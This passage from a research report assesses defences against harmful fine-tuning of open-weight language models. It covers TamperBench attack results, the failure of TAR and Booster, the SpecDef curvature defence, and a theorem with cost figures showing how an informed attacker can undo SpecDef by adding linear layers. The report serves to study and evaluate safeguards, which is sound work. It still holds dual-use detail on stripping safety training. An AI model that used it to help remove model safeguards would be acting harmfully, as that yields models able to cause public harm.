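Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA averaged 0.81, so restricting the updates to low rank barely weakened the attack. The most effective attack combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts and averaged 0.84. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer, and LoRA brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93.

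Most of the defences made little difference. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from not following the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three base and instruction-tuned models. Four of the seven left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended one on both instruction-tuned models. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores below 10%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm.

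The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short LoRA run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every score stayed at 0.82 or higher with the same defences. Defences built into the weights may therefore help in the accident setting, even though they fail against a determined attacker.

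TamperBench tests refusals, so its results are less informative about models that lack dangerous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues tested one model whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of its pretraining data. It was among the slowest to reach 60% on biosecurity questions, but at the highest learning rate it got there within about 130 steps. In such a test, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as training data.

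### Slowing training by raising the curvature

Rosati and colleagues set out to explain what a built-in defence could achieve at all. They start from the fact that the curvature of a loss limits how large a training step can be. Take a loss with two weights, u and v:

loss = ½(Lu² + v²).

A gradient step of size η multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. If η is larger than 2/L, u grows at every step and training diverges. When L = 1, a step size of 1 brings both weights to zero in one step. When L = 10,000, the step size has to stay below 0.0002, so halving v takes at least about 3,500 steps. If L is large enough, the steps have to be so small that the computer's limited precision makes them useless.

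In a deep network, large singular values can produce this curvature. Suppose three layers compute W₃W₂W₁x. If training changes W₁ and W₃ by small amounts D₁ and D₃, the output gains a term D₃W₂D₁x, whose size depends on the singular values of W₂. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that the largest singular value of a weight matrix, multiplied by factors from the surrounding layers, is a lower bound on the largest curvature. The bound can be weak if the directions that neighbouring matrices amplify most don't align.

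Their defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. It takes a matrix W = UΣVᵀ, multiplies its largest strengths by a factor α to get W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, and inserts a compensating layer C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ after it. The two together give

CW̃ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹UᵀUΣ̃Vᵀ
= UΣVᵀ
= W.

For example, if W has strengths 2 and 1 and α is 1,000, W̃ has strengths 2,000 and 1, while C has strengths 0.001 and 1. Every output stays the same apart from rounding. On Llama 3.1 8B, scores on four standard tests changed by at most one point even with α at a billion.

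Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a model from which an earlier method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the knowledge back within 20 to 120 steps. With α = 10,000, training diverged in every run at every learning rate, leaving the attacker with a broken model that scored about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Three optimisers designed to handle curvature also diverged once α was large enough.

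SpecDef can speed up harmful training if α is too small, because the gradients grow while the steps are still stable. An α large enough to work also blocks harmless training, so the model fails the trainability condition that *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists as optional.

The theory behind the defence also does not fully support the phrase "provably slow". Rosati and colleagues cite upper bounds on the number of training steps needed, so a particular run may need far fewer. The limit on the step size explains the experiments better.

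### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure against someone who recognises the inserted layers. Hiding those layers better would not solve the problem, because of a theorem in the same paper. Suppose a network has n weight matrices and its largest singular value is M. For any whole number k, an informed attacker can build an equivalent network whose largest singular value is at most

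M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. The network then has about k times as many layers as before, so the attacker's cost grows linearly with k while the defender's advantage shrinks to its k-th root.

To bring the strengths down to a tolerable level s, the attacker needs k = log M / log s. If s is 100 and the defender has raised M to a million, k is 3. Squaring M to a trillion only doubles k to 6. The defender also can't raise M indefinitely, because computers represent numbers with limited precision.

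In an experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, restoring fast training after SpecDef required making the model about 4 times as large for α = 10⁵, 6 times for 10⁶ and 10 times for 10⁷. SpecDef had already roughly doubled the model's size. At α = 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many consumer graphics cards have enough memory for this. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase would stop anyone without a large computing cluster, but not a well-funded company or a state.

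Whether the theorem rules out a defence depends on how the defence works. A companion result shows that, under common assumptions about the data and the nonlinear parts of the network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. The theorem therefore covers defences that slow training through unlimited curvature. A developer might instead try to trap training in a bad local minimum, or to place the model far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues dismiss these options because earlier research found them ineffective or impractical, which is reasonable but doesn't prove that they can't work.

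### Slow to reach or impossible to represent

SpecDef and TAR change only how long ordinary training takes to reach a given model. Every model the attacker could represent before, including the harmful ones, remains in the update class. By contrast, a rank limit on a hosted service excludes some models completely, so no amount of extra training can reach them.

This difference affects how long a defence lasts. An attacker who has the weights can wait for cheaper computers or a better optimiser, or set the weights directly without any training. Only one attacker needs to succeed, since that person can publish the result for everyone else. Tamirisa and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

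A provider that controls the training can use slow training to limit how far the weights move. If each step moves the weights by at most s and the provider allows n steps in total, the weights end up within a distance ns of the original. This is the distance limit discussed earlier, provided that n counts the steps in every job that builds on the same model, and nobody can count those steps if the weights are open.

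Even a perfectly enforced limit can allow harmful updates. The LoRA attacks in TamperBench stayed within a class of updates that several services offer, and they did almost as much damage as full fine-tuning. The services can also screen the data and test the finished model, and an attacker who has the model file can skip both checks. But these protections don't come from limiting the class of updates.

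Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing defences for what they call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to cause harm, but not for the security regime, where someone is. These regimes match the accident and adversary settings in this report. SpecDef suits the safety regime only partly, because a user whose harmless training keeps diverging has good reason to look for a way to undo the defence, which would also remove its protection against accidents.
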